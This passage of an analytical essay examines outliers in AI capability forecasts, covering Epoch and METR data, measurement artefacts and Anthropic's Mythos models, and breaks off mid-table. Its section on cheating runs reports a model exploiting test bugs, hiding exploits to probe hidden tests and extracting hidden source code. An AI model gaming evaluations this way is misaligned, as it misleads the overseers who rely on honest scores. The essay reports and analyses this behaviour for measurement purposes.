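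Suppose the prediction has a standard deviation of 1.2 points and the new score is 3 points higher than expected. The estimated level rises by 2.0 points if the score is as precise as o1's, but by only 0.8 if it is as imprecise as Claude Fable 5's. In this framework, an additive outlier is an unusually large ε and a level shift is an unusually large η, so the earlier classification still applies.

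I would choose this model over a daily grid, but thirteen scores are too few to estimate the drift and the size of ordinary shocks well. The simple version also assumes that measurement errors are independent, although models in the index share benchmarks. And if the forecaster fits it only to record-setting scores, it will miss what the other methods miss.

### Leaving out one company at a time

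OpenAI made ten of the thirteen models in Epoch's reasoning series, so an error shared by OpenAI's models would not look isolated. If a flaw raised all ten scores by 3 points, the fitted line would rise by about 2.3 points on average. OpenAI's models would be less than a point above the line, and the other three would look like the outliers.

One check is to remove a company's models, recompute the records from the rest and refit the line. The table shows the results for Epoch AI's scores.

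| Company left out | Records in the fit | Slope, points a year | Forecast for 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 14.2 | 169.9 |
| Anthropic | 12 | 14.0 | 169.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 11 | 14.2 | 170.0 |
| OpenAI | 11 | 13.9 | 167.3 |

Leaving out any one company hardly changes the slope, so no single company accounts for the pace. Without OpenAI, the forecast is 2.6 points lower, or about two months of progress. That gap could be OpenAI's real lead or a shared error in its scores, and the refit doesn't distinguish between the two.

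Removing OpenAI also makes the newest record, Claude Fable 5, look like a larger jump. It is 0.5 points above the full line but 3.0 points above the line without OpenAI, because the best earlier model from any company other than OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 4.8 points lower than Fable 5. Fable 5 was therefore a large improvement for Anthropic but raised the overall frontier only slightly.

This check can't find errors that affect every company. In Costa's audit of public evidence on AI progress, 52 of 71 quantitative results came from METR's current time-horizon programme. Those 52 results share tasks and scoring methods, so a flaw in either could affect them all. Leaving out one benchmark or one evaluator at a time is a useful second check where enough data remain.

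### How Epoch AI tests its trend lines

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether a trend survives changes in the data. It covers four measures of capability and prepares each in four ways:

- models that set a record on release
- the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants
- the best score available on each day, carried forward between records
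- the same daily series with straight lines between records, so that frequent releases don't look like faster progress

Epoch fitted eight curves to each version: a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with an optional break, and five curves that accelerate in different ways.

Epoch compared the curves by expanding-window validation. It fitted each curve to the data in a window, measured how well the curve predicted later data, then added one observation to the window and repeated. For the ECI, the first window ended in June 2024. Before comparing the curves, Epoch chose the average error over the following six months as its main criterion. Validation of this kind is a good safeguard against a curve that bends to fit one unusual release, since such a curve will usually predict the next releases badly.

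Epoch then checks whether the top-ranked curve depends on a few observations. It drops one release at a time, or one block of 10% of the days in the daily versions, and ranks the curves again. Any curve that beats the original top-ranked curve in at least 5% of these trials joins the set of best-performing curves. In a series of twenty or fewer releases, each trial is at least 5% of the total, so dropping a single influential model is enough to add another curve to the set. Epoch describes the method as approximate, not as a formal test.

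Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on three of the four measures, but several accelerating curves also did well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. In the validation, each curve is fitted without later releases, but the ECI scores in every window come from a joint fit that includes later results, so a forecaster in June 2024 would have had somewhat different scores.

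### How soon a faster pace shows up

Ho and colleagues used simulations to test how quickly their scale would reveal a doubling in the pace of progress. In a typical simulation, they generated 30 benchmarks and 600 models spread over ten years, and gave each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks. They estimated capabilities from those scores and fitted two joined straight lines to the frontier, estimating the date of the break as part of the fit. They counted the result as an acceleration if the second slope was steep enough relative to the first.

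The method detected a doubled slope within two to three months when noise was moderate and every model followed the faster trend. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was also slower when only a quarter of the models followed the faster trend.

This speed comes with false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, the method reported one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the pace has doubled. Even if the method never missed a real doubling, an alarm would raise that probability only to about 23%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to prompt further investigation.

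The simulated data may also contain too little noise. The paper's formula adds random noise to capability before the acceleration but not after it. If the simulations followed the formula literally, an acceleration would take longer to detect in real data than in the simulations.

### Different curves through the same points

Whether a release is an outlier depends on the curve it is compared with. A model well above an exponential trend may lie exactly on a faster-growing one, and it is debatable which curve is right for METR's data.

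*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses the results of individual tasks by fitting four curves for the growth of ability. One corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, two allow faster growth and one levels off. All four fitted about equally well, but their forecasts differed by years. On average, the exponential curve reached a one-month horizon in September 2028 and the quadratic curve in November 2027. The curve that levels off almost never reached it.

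A METR researcher replied that METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that some of the curves would probably fit the earlier trend badly. An updated comparison that included the older models still found little difference in fit, although a single smooth curve fit a visible bend in the data poorly. The comparison used leave-one-out scores, which mainly test how well a curve fills gaps between known results. They are a weaker test of forecasts than Epoch's expanding windows.

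Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that the data are also compatible with a slowdown. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 frontier models released up to November 2025 and found that growth peaked in June 2025. The S-curve's squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But they fitted the S-curve to the horizons themselves, while METR fits their logarithms, so measuring both errors on the original scale favours the S-curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and present the slowdown as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast.

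METR objects to S-curves because their early part looks exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings. Later releases support this objection. An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the point of fastest growth. GPT-5, released two months after that point, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, which implies a ceiling of roughly five hours at most. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the same week as the paper, had a horizon of about 12 hours.

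Ge and colleagues also fitted a model that multiplies separate S-curves for basic ability and reasoning. It stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off. The November results from Kinniment and colleagues show no levelling off. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, models will reach a one-month horizon around September 2027, before the 95% interval that the exponential curve gave in the four-curve analysis. The newer figures come from a different set of tasks, so a change of scale may explain some of the difference.

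## Anomalies that came from the measurement

Whichever curve a forecaster fits, some of the data points may be wrong for reasons unrelated to the pace of progress. A measurement artefact is an unusual score caused by the test, the scoring or the model version tested, rather than by the capability of the released model. An artefact often leaves evidence that an analyst can check straight away, whereas only later releases can reveal an outlier's type.

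Costa treats a score as the joint result of the model's capability, the version of the benchmark, the prompts and software around the model, the computing budget, the judge and the date, plus random error. An artefact appears when one of the other ingredients changes and the forecaster reads the change as capability. There are five common sources:

- The company submits a version of the model that it never releases.
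- The tester allows more computing at test time than ordinary users get, for example by letting the model reason for longer or make many attempts.
- Test questions leak into the training data, and the model recalls answers it could not have worked out.
- The model cheats, and the scoring program counts the result as a success.
- The evaluator changes the judge, or the statistical model that turns raw results into a score. Costa cites evidence that the same set of answers can get different scores when one AI judge replaces another.

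Testing an unreleased version of a model usually produces an additive outlier, and a change in scoring produces a level shift unless the evaluator also recalculates the old scores. Measurement artefacts can also make scores too low, since a model tested with a small computing budget can score below its actual ability.

### Llama 4 Maverick on a chatbot leaderboard

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417 on LMArena, a leaderboard where people compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. The rating put Maverick second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Meta had submitted a different version from the one it released, an experimental model tuned for conversation. LMArena added the released version within about a week, and it ranked 32nd.

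Epoch AI gives Llama 4 Maverick an ECI score of 133.0, with a 90% interval from 128.5 to 135.0. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the frontier model at the time, scored 144.6, and o3 reached 147.1 ten days later. The top of Maverick's interval is more than 7 points below the bottom of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The first model to pass 133 was o1-mini, about seven months before Maverick.

The low ECI score alone would not have proved the leaderboard wrong. Costa points out that leaderboards of this kind measure how useful people find a chatbot, not how well it does on hard benchmarks. The released version's ranking is much better evidence, because it came from the same leaderboard and voting system, and the main change was the model.

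The inflated rating would not have entered a frontier series, because it put Maverick in second place and such a series includes only records. But it could have badly distorted a forecast for Meta alone. Meta's best earlier model, Llama 3.1-405B, scored 129.0 in July 2024. With Maverick at 133.0, Meta was gaining about 6 points a year. An analyst who trusted the leaderboard and gave Maverick the same score as Gemini 2.5 Pro would have calculated a gain of 22 points a year.

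### o3 on FrontierMath

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and said the model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, when no other model had solved more than 2%. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%.

Part of the explanation is the amount of computing used. OpenAI had said its own result came from aggressive test-time settings, and Epoch suggested that OpenAI might also have used a stronger scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December version on its own puzzles, also reported that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and product use, and that all its computing tiers were smaller than the one the foundation had tested.

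The questions may also have differed, because OpenAI's result may have come from an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. This can't explain the whole gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems is 29 correct answers. If the 290 included all 180 earlier problems, and every correct answer was among those 180, the released o3 would still have scored only 16% on the earlier set. The rest of the gap must come mostly from differences in the model, the scaffold and the amount of computing, and the two published scores are not enough to determine how much each contributed.

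The 25% is a valid point in a series that tracks what a company can achieve at high cost before release, but an artefact in a series that tracks released models, because nobody could buy the system that scored it.

Using the announcement date can also make a correct score an outlier. The released version of o3 scored 147.1, which is 1.4 points above Epoch's trend line on its April release date. Plotted at the December announcement, the same score would be 6 points above the line. Each score therefore needs the release date of the version that was tested.

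### METR's corrected curve

For each AI model, METR fits an S-curve defined by the time horizon and a slope, which sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Until 3 March 2026, the fitting procedure also penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Statisticians often use such penalties, called regularization, to prevent extreme estimates, but METR describes its use here as a modelling mistake.

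A shallower curve raises the horizon of a strong model and lowers that of a weak one. Suppose a strong model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks. In METR's formula, a slope of 1 puts its 50% horizon at four times that length, or 8 hours. With a slope of 0.8, the curve falls more slowly from 80% to 50%, so the horizon is 11.3 hours. A weak model that succeeds on 20% of two-hour tasks has a horizon of 30 minutes with a slope of 1 and 21 minutes with a slope of 0.8.

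The mistake therefore stretched the scale at both ends. Correcting it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. According to a footnote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours when first published on 20 February and about 12 hours after the correction. If horizons double every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues estimate, the difference is about one month of progress. It is also small compared with the 95% interval, which ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

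A search for outliers would probably have missed this error, because it grew with capability and so changed the slope of the trend without making any one model stand out. For the same reason, an analyst has to replace all the old horizons together. Comparing a corrected figure for a new model with uncorrected figures for earlier ones would make progress look slower than it was.

Other defensible choices would change the horizons again. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises them by 28% to 47%, because using only the times of people who succeeded underestimates how hard the tasks are.

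### Runs in which the model cheated

METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard scaffold. The model sometimes hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests, and in one case it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

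A METR evaluation has about a thousand runs. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for cheating, and several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores. METR's standard rule counts a cheating run as a failure, and the choice of rule made a very large difference for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
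|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The first and last figures differ by more than four and a half doublings, which is over 16 months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months. No outlier correction discussed so far involves an ambiguity that large in a single score.

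None of the three rules for scoring cheating is neutral. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do, although finding an exploit can take real skill. Counting it as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, which is sometimes false. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the upper limit was 11,400 hours.

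For a forecast, the standard rule is the most sensible of the three, because it keeps scores comparable with those of earlier models and gives no credit for exploiting a broken test. Undetected cheating would still inflate the result. METR also believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often models cheat, so a change in instructions could change the measured horizon even if ability stayed the same. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

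### Checks that do not use the trend

The most direct way to check a score is to rerun the test independently. A run with the developer's own settings shows whether the original score can be reproduced, and a second run with standard settings shows whether it is comparable with other models' scores. Epoch's test of o3 revealed the gap but couldn't fully explain it, because it changed the model and perhaps several settings at once.

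METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was also not fully independent. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account. METR understood that the teams were checking for confidential material, and says it did not change its conclusions or tone in response.

When a developer announces a score before release, analysts should test the released version first, since this takes less work. They need the exact model name, date and reasoning setting, because one product name can cover several versions. Maverick's two leaderboard ranks show how much results can differ between versions.

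Fresh or private questions can reveal leaks, but a gap between scores on old and new questions does not prove a leak. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Dropping them changed most models' time horizons by no more than 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, which looks like the effect of having seen the answers.

METR found that nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 always succeeded at one of these, training a small chatbot, while Claude Opus 4.5 never had. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorization in simple checks. Most RE-Bench tasks involve optimizing something, and Opus 4.6 is also strong on other tasks of that kind. METR concluded that the scores seemed legitimate and that a few tasks can change the estimate a lot.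 An analyst who automatically removed the public tasks would have discarded evidence of what was probably real skill.

The last check is agreement with benchmarks that use different questions and scoring. OpenAI shared other results for GPT-5.6 Sol with METR, which helped persuade METR that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. Epoch's later ECI score of 161.1, slightly below Claude Fable 5's 162.5, supports that conclusion, because a model with a true horizon of 270 hours should have stood out much more. But disagreement between benchmarks is weaker evidence of a measurement error than a failed rerun, because a real advance may be confined to one kind of task.

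### Why distance from the line is not enough

A large residual is a good reason to run these checks early, but it shouldn't replace them. If an analyst had placed Llama 4 Maverick level with Gemini 2.5 Pro, based on the leaderboard, it would have been less than a point from Epoch's trend line. Its ECI score of 133.0 is 12 points below the line. A rule that rejects scores with large residuals would have accepted the inflated score and rejected the better one. When such a rule removes valid scores, it also makes prediction intervals too narrow, as in Chen and Liu's simulations.

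The trend is just as poor a guide to how cheating should be treated. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, so a forecaster who expects horizons to double every 3.6 months would predict about 32 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol's release in July. Discarding the cheating runs gives 71 hours, and counting them as failures gives 11.3. On a logarithmic scale, 71 is slightly closer to the prediction, so this forecaster would discard the runs. Someone who expects a doubling every seven months would predict about 20 hours and count the same runs as failures. Each would choose the rule that fitted their forecast and then treat the result as evidence for it.

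METR cited the long-term trend, alongside the other benchmarks, when it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models. This was reasonable for a decision that could not wait, since past progress is relevant to what a new model can probably do. But a forecaster can't use that judgement as new evidence that the trend has continued.

The practical objection is that evidence from checks often arrives too late. The delay was about a week for Maverick but four months for o3, because outsiders could not test o3 until OpenAI released it. METR's evaluations typically take at least one to two weeks. METR published its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fifteen days after the release and corrected it eleven days later. In some cases a rerun may not help. METR considers its task suite unreliable above 16 hours, which also makes Claude Mythos Preview's horizon uncertain, and rerunning the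 same tasks would not add longer ones.

A forecaster who has to publish in the meantime can keep the score and give it a larger measurement error. With a standard deviation of 1.2 points for its prediction, the state-space model from the previous section raises its estimated level by 1.6 points when a new score is 6 points higher than expected and about as precise as Claude Fable 5's. Adding an error with a standard deviation of 3 points because the score is unverified reduces the rise to 0.6 points. If a rerun confirms the result, the forecaster removes the extra error and the rise returns to 1.6 points.

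The extra error slows the forecast's response to a real jump, so in the weeks before the check is done it has some of the same drawback as a correction. Unlike a correction, though, it leaves the score in the data, and the forecaster has said which check would restore the score's weight. It also helps to publish the forecast with and without the extra error, so that readers can see how much depends on the missing check.

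The forecaster should base the size of the allowance on how often unverified scores have needed correction and by how much, and should apply it equally to scores above, below and on the trend line. A forecaster who enlarges it only for surprising results is again discounting scores because they depart from the trend.

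## Two apparent real changes: reasoning models in 2024 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

When an unusual score passes every check, the forecaster has to decide how much of the jump will last. For two jumps since 2024, enough later scores are public to show what happened next. Reasoning models raised both frontier capability and its rate of improvement. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. It was far above Anthropic's own trend but much closer to the trend for the whole field.

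### The break of 2024

In Epoch AI's April 2026 comparison, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on three measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of several mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. In ARIMA outlier terms, this is a level shift and a slope change at about the same time.

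The fourth measure, an index based on WeirdML V2, showed no break, and a single straight line fitted it best. WeirdML V2 asks models to write code for unusual machine-learning problems. Its format may explain the lack of a break, because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools, and companies have not concentrated their recent training on such conditions. The index also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a break would be hard to detect.

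"Reasoning" is a loose name for the cause. Epoch AI notes that, within a few months, companies used more computing power when models answered questions, relied more on reinforcement learning late in training, and taught models to write out their reasoning. The three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answers. Forecasters therefore have reason to be cautious about applying the faster pace to work that is harder to check.

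In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-mini, is 4.0 points above the non-reasoning line, just inside the 90% prediction interval. OpenAI's o1, released three months later, is 8.4 points above the line and 3.5 points above the top of the interval. An analyst who screened releases one at a time would have flagged o1 as an outlier but not o1-mini.

### What removing o1 would have done to forecasts

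Suppose a forecaster on 17 December 2024, the day OpenAI released o1, wanted to predict the frontier a year ahead. The target is the record score of 155.1 that GPT-5.2 Pro set on 11 December 2025. The table uses the September 2026 scores throughout.

| Treatment of o1-mini and o1 | Pace, points a year | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove both | 5.4 | 138.6 | −16.4 |
| Keep both in a single straight line | 8.4 | 145.0 | −10.1 |
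| Level shift: start from o1 at the old pace | 5.4 | 148.0 | −7.1 |
| Slope change: start from o1 at the pace between o1-mini and o1 | 22.9 | 165.2 | +10.1 |

Removing o1-mini and o1 gives by far the worst forecast, too low by nearly fourteen months of progress at the pace that followed. The removal also looks better supported than it is, because without those two models, three ordinary models from late 2024 become records again and fall close to the old trend. The forecaster would then have eight points that fit the trend and two apparent anomalies.

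The slope change was the right kind of explanation, but two models released 96 days apart were a poor basis for estimating its size. Weighting the last two forecasts equally would have missed by only 1.5 points, but nothing known in December 2024 justified equal weights.

A forecaster at the time, using the 2025 version of the scale, would also have seen a gap about half as large between o1-mini and o1. That would have made o1 look less unusual and lowered a slope estimated from the two models.

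Epoch AI counts every new model after GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as a reasoning model. A forecaster who kept excluding reasoning models would have had no new data after that point.

### A bend in Anthropic's index

The *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's capabilities and risks, introduced Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The Anthropic ECI (AECI) covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's because few models and benchmarks connect the internal results with the public ones.

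Anthropic then tested whether the pace had changed. It took the best AECI score for each of its models, kept only the models that advanced its frontier, and split the series at one of the three models before Mythos Preview. It fitted a line to each part and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the split point.

The slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the split is at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it is at Opus 4.6. The second figure is much larger because Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only 61 days after releasing Opus 4.6. Over that period, an error of 1 point in the newest score changes the slope by about 6 points a year. Anthropic's 95% interval for Mythos Preview, as recalculated in June, runs from 2.7 points below the estimate to 3.9 points above it. An error of that size could lower the slope by about 16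 points a year or raise it by about 24.

Anthropic removed families of benchmarks and groups of models to see whether the ratio held. It also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break when it first appears. This second check is useful because the newest point in a short series always has high leverage.

Anthropic's account of the results is not entirely consistent. It says the ratio stayed relatively stable when it removed benchmarks and models, but concludes that the size of the bend "varies significantly" across changes to the data and method. It names the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty. Most of the benchmarks were too easy to measure Mythos Preview precisely, so the model's score depended heavily on the few that were hard enough. The evidence for some upward bend is therefore stronger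 than the evidence for any particular ratio.

### Why Anthropic did not credit AI

A steeper slope would matter more if AI systems were causing it, because each model could then help to build a better one. Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking this had not happened at the scale its safety policy is concerned with, a doubling of the pace of progress:

- Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they said earlier AI models had given no significant help.
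- The bend reflects work done before Mythos Preview existed, so it can't show what Mythos Preview contributes to later models.
- Technical staff put their productivity gain from the model at about fourfold on average, but research also needs computing power. Anthropic estimated that the overall gain in pace was below twofold, and that reaching twofold would take a productivity gain about ten times larger.
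- Several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution turned out, on inspection, to be smaller or different from what people first thought.

The first reason is the most direct, but Anthropic could give little public evidence for it because the research is sensitive. The second changes which models might be responsible but does not rule out AI as a cause. The third rests on a survey, and an outside estimate supports it. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* cites a researcher at Redwood Research who put the true productivity gain at around 1.6-fold, which Todd converts into a 1.2-fold increase in the pace of progress.

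The shape of the jump matters more for a forecast than its cause. A discovery made entirely by people can raise the capability of every later model, which would be a level shift. Evidence against a feedback loop mainly makes a continuing slope change less likely.

### What the next model could show

Todd considers several explanations for the jump, and each implies a different future for the series. If Mythos Preview's score was a fluke, it was an additive outlier. If Anthropic had been behind other companies and caught up, the jump was a level shift for Anthropic but may not have been unusual for the field.

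An unusually large training run could bring forward later gains, which would look like a temporary change. Todd takes the model's price, about five times higher, as a sign that it was about five times larger. A new ability to learn general skills for long tasks, or AI speeding up Anthropic's research, would produce a slope change. Todd thinks both of these are less likely than a fluke, catching up or a large training run.

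Anthropic's next frontier model, Claude Mythos 5, came 63 days after Mythos Preview and helps distinguish between the explanations. Anthropic had fitted the earlier trend to its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6. That line rises 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. The table shows how much the score should have changed from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 under each explanation.

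| Explanation | Expected change in AECI |
|---|---|
| Additive outlier | −3.5 |
| Temporary change, with 70% of the jump left after one release | +0.6 |
| Level shift | +2.3 |
| Slope change to 28.8 points a year | +5.0 |
| Slope change to 67.4 points a year | +11.6 |

The actual change was +2.4 points, from 158.9 for the best version of Mythos Preview to 161.3 for Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic interprets the result as the old trend line "simply shifted up by the Mythos Preview capability jump", which amounts to a level shift. Both scores come from the same refit of the index, but the 5.8 points and the slopes in the table come from earlier versions.

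The scores are too imprecise for this agreement to be decisive. If their errors were independent, the difference between the two scores would have a standard error of about 2.7 points. The observed change would then be more than two standard errors from the additive outlier's prediction and about three and a half from the steepest slope's, but within one standard error of the predictions from both the temporary change and the slope of 28.8. The errors are probably positively correlated, because the models share benchmarks, so the estimated difference is likely to be somewhat more precise than this. Mythos 5 is good evidence against both a fluke and a fourfold acceleration, but it does little to distinguish the possibilities in between.

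Shared benchmarks can also make an artefact look like a lasting gain, because both scores would be too high if Anthropic's internal tests favoured models of this type. METR provided a partial check by running Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. According to the excerpt from METR's report that Anthropic published, Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve.

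### Why the Opus models did not settle it

Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days after Mythos Preview, was only 1.0 point above the old trend line. On a smaller set of 11 benchmarks, Anthropic later scored Opus 4.8 at 155.5, Opus 4.7 at 154.1 and Mythos Preview at 158.3. It judged that Opus 4.8 did not change the slope analysis. A forecaster could easily conclude that the series had returned to its trend and that Mythos Preview was a temporary anomaly.

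Treating Opus 4.7 as the next observation after Mythos Preview would confuse two series. Testing for an additive outlier requires the next observation of the same kind, and the Opus models appear to be smaller and cheaper than the Mythos models. thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, attributes the gap between the two models mainly to Mythos Preview's ability to use its extra size. On that view, Mythos 5 shows whether the gain from a larger model lasted, since Opus 4.7 reflects what Anthropic could do with a model of the old size.

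The nine days after Mythos Preview's announcement were also too short for it to contribute much to Opus 4.7's development. Anthropic had used an early version of Mythos Preview internally since 24 February, but that still left less than two months. Opus 4.7's score is therefore weak evidence of whether Mythos Preview would speed up later research.

Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview may not be independent. A commenter on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay about the jump, suggests that Anthropic might have distilled Opus 4.7 from Mythos Preview (trained the smaller model on the larger one's outputs). If so, Opus 4.7's place on the old line would be partly an effect of the jump, and it might have fallen below the line without Mythos Preview.

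Claude Opus 5 then weakened the argument from the smaller models. It was the first Opus model above the old trend. In its July *System Card* (2026), Anthropic gives Opus 5 a score of 162.1, nominally its highest so far but statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's 161.3. Anthropic saw no further change of slope and no sudden change in its internal measures of AI-assisted research with Opus 5, but it called the picture "not conclusive".

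A level shift can explain this sequence if methods that first worked in a very large model reached a smaller one about three and a half months later. A modest slope change can also explain it. A purely temporary advantage from one large training run fits less well, because that advantage should have shrunk relative to the trend, but an Opus model caught up with the larger model instead.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and the *System Card* (2026) describes it as the company's most capable model. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of that card, reports that the model's AECI score was right on the "Mythos-era trend" and that METR's preliminary tests found the model better than public models, especially on tasks with clear, continuous measures of success. The Mythos-era trend began in April and had very few points by September, so the AECI score is stronger evidence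 against another jump than against a moderately steeper slope.

### An outlier for Anthropic, but not for the field

The AECI analysis compares Anthropic's models only with each other. Epoch's September data have no score for Mythos Preview but include Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic released to the public. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, but its extra safeguards can pass requests on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to Opus 4.8, so tests in those areas may understate the underlying model's capability.

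Fable 5 extended Anthropic's jump, but it was an ordinary record for the field. Its score of 162.5 was only half a point above Epoch AI's line for the field, which was at 162.0. A line fitted without Fable 5 would be at about 161.8, so the gap would still be less than a point.

A forecaster needs a public score for Mythos Preview to compare it with both trends. Todd reports an outside estimate of about 161, made by converting Anthropic's figures to Epoch's scale, and adds that it is probably slightly too high. In Epoch's data, Anthropic's nine record models from Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4.6 follow a line that rises 14.0 points a year, close to the slope on Anthropic's own index. A score of 161 would be 5.6 points above that line.

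Claude Mythos Preview's score is less unusual when compared with the field's trend. A line through the eleven reasoning records up to March 2026 reaches 158.8 on 7 April, while Anthropic's line reaches only 155.4. Of the 5.6 points by which the score exceeds Anthropic's line, 3.4 would therefore have brought Anthropic up to the field's trend, and only 2.2 would have taken it beyond. Given the scatter of earlier records, the score is 3.5 standard errors above Anthropic's line but 1.8 above the field's. A forecaster following Anthropic would have good reason to investigate the score, but one following the whole field might not notice it.

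Sixteen days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7. If the outside estimate is about right, the field would have reached Mythos Preview's level by late April even without Anthropic.

Todd had suggested watching whether the next one or two large releases were also above the trend. GPT-5.5 Pro was 2.3 points above the line fitted to data up to March, and Fable 5 was 1.4 above it. But GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, both released in July, were each about 1.2 points below. If the field had sped up, scores should have risen further and further above the old line, so the releases up to August show little sign of a faster pace.

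The public scores also support Anthropic's account of its own models, except for Opus 5. On the public index, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 are within half a point of Anthropic's old trend line, and Fable 5 is 4.6 points above it. Opus 5 is level with Mythos 5 on Anthropic's index but only 2.0 points above the old line on the public one, which is within the ordinary scatter. Whether Opus 5 left the old trend therefore depends on which benchmarks the forecaster uses.

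### A bigger jump in cybersecurity

A model can be ordinary overall but unusual at one kind of task. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the linear trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

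By comparison, the outside estimate of 161 puts Mythos Preview about two months ahead of the field in general capability. A forecaster who considered it unremarkable because of that score would have missed the jump that mattered most to people who defend software.

The cyber result depends on which version of the model evaluators tested. Epoch AI distinguishes an early internal checkpoint from the much stronger version that partners received in April. The early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5, and some evaluators had tested only that one, which led some people to conclude that Mythos Preview was nothing special. Scores were also near the maximum on several of the tests first used to compare the two companies' models, so those tests could not show a large gap.

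The benchmarks mostly measure how well a model turns a known software weakness into a working attack, or exploit. Evidence about finding new weaknesses is less clear. Among 21 notable organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI cautions that much of the increase could reflect more searching, because Anthropic's partner programme included up to $100 million in usage credits. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, reported that the model found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

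The seven-month lead is therefore good evidence of a jump in the ability to write exploits, but adding seven months to forecasts of every cyber skill, let alone general capability, would be a mistake.

### A backtest from April 2026

To test each treatment of Mythos Preview, suppose a forecaster on 7 April 2026 used the outside estimate of 161 and tried to predict the score of a new record model on 9 June. The actual result was Fable 5's score of 162.5. All the other scores come from Epoch's September snapshot, so a change of scale can't affect the comparison.

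The forecaster can apply each treatment to Anthropic's record models alone or to the records of the whole field. "Keep" means adding Mythos Preview to an ordinary straight-line fit. The level shift starts from 161 and continues at the old pace. The two slope changes also start from 161, but one multiplies the old pace by the lowest ratio in Anthropic's analysis and the other by the highest.

| Treatment of Mythos Preview | Forecast from Anthropic's series | Error | Forecast from the field's series | Error |
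|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | 157.9 | −4.6 | 161.1 | −1.4 |
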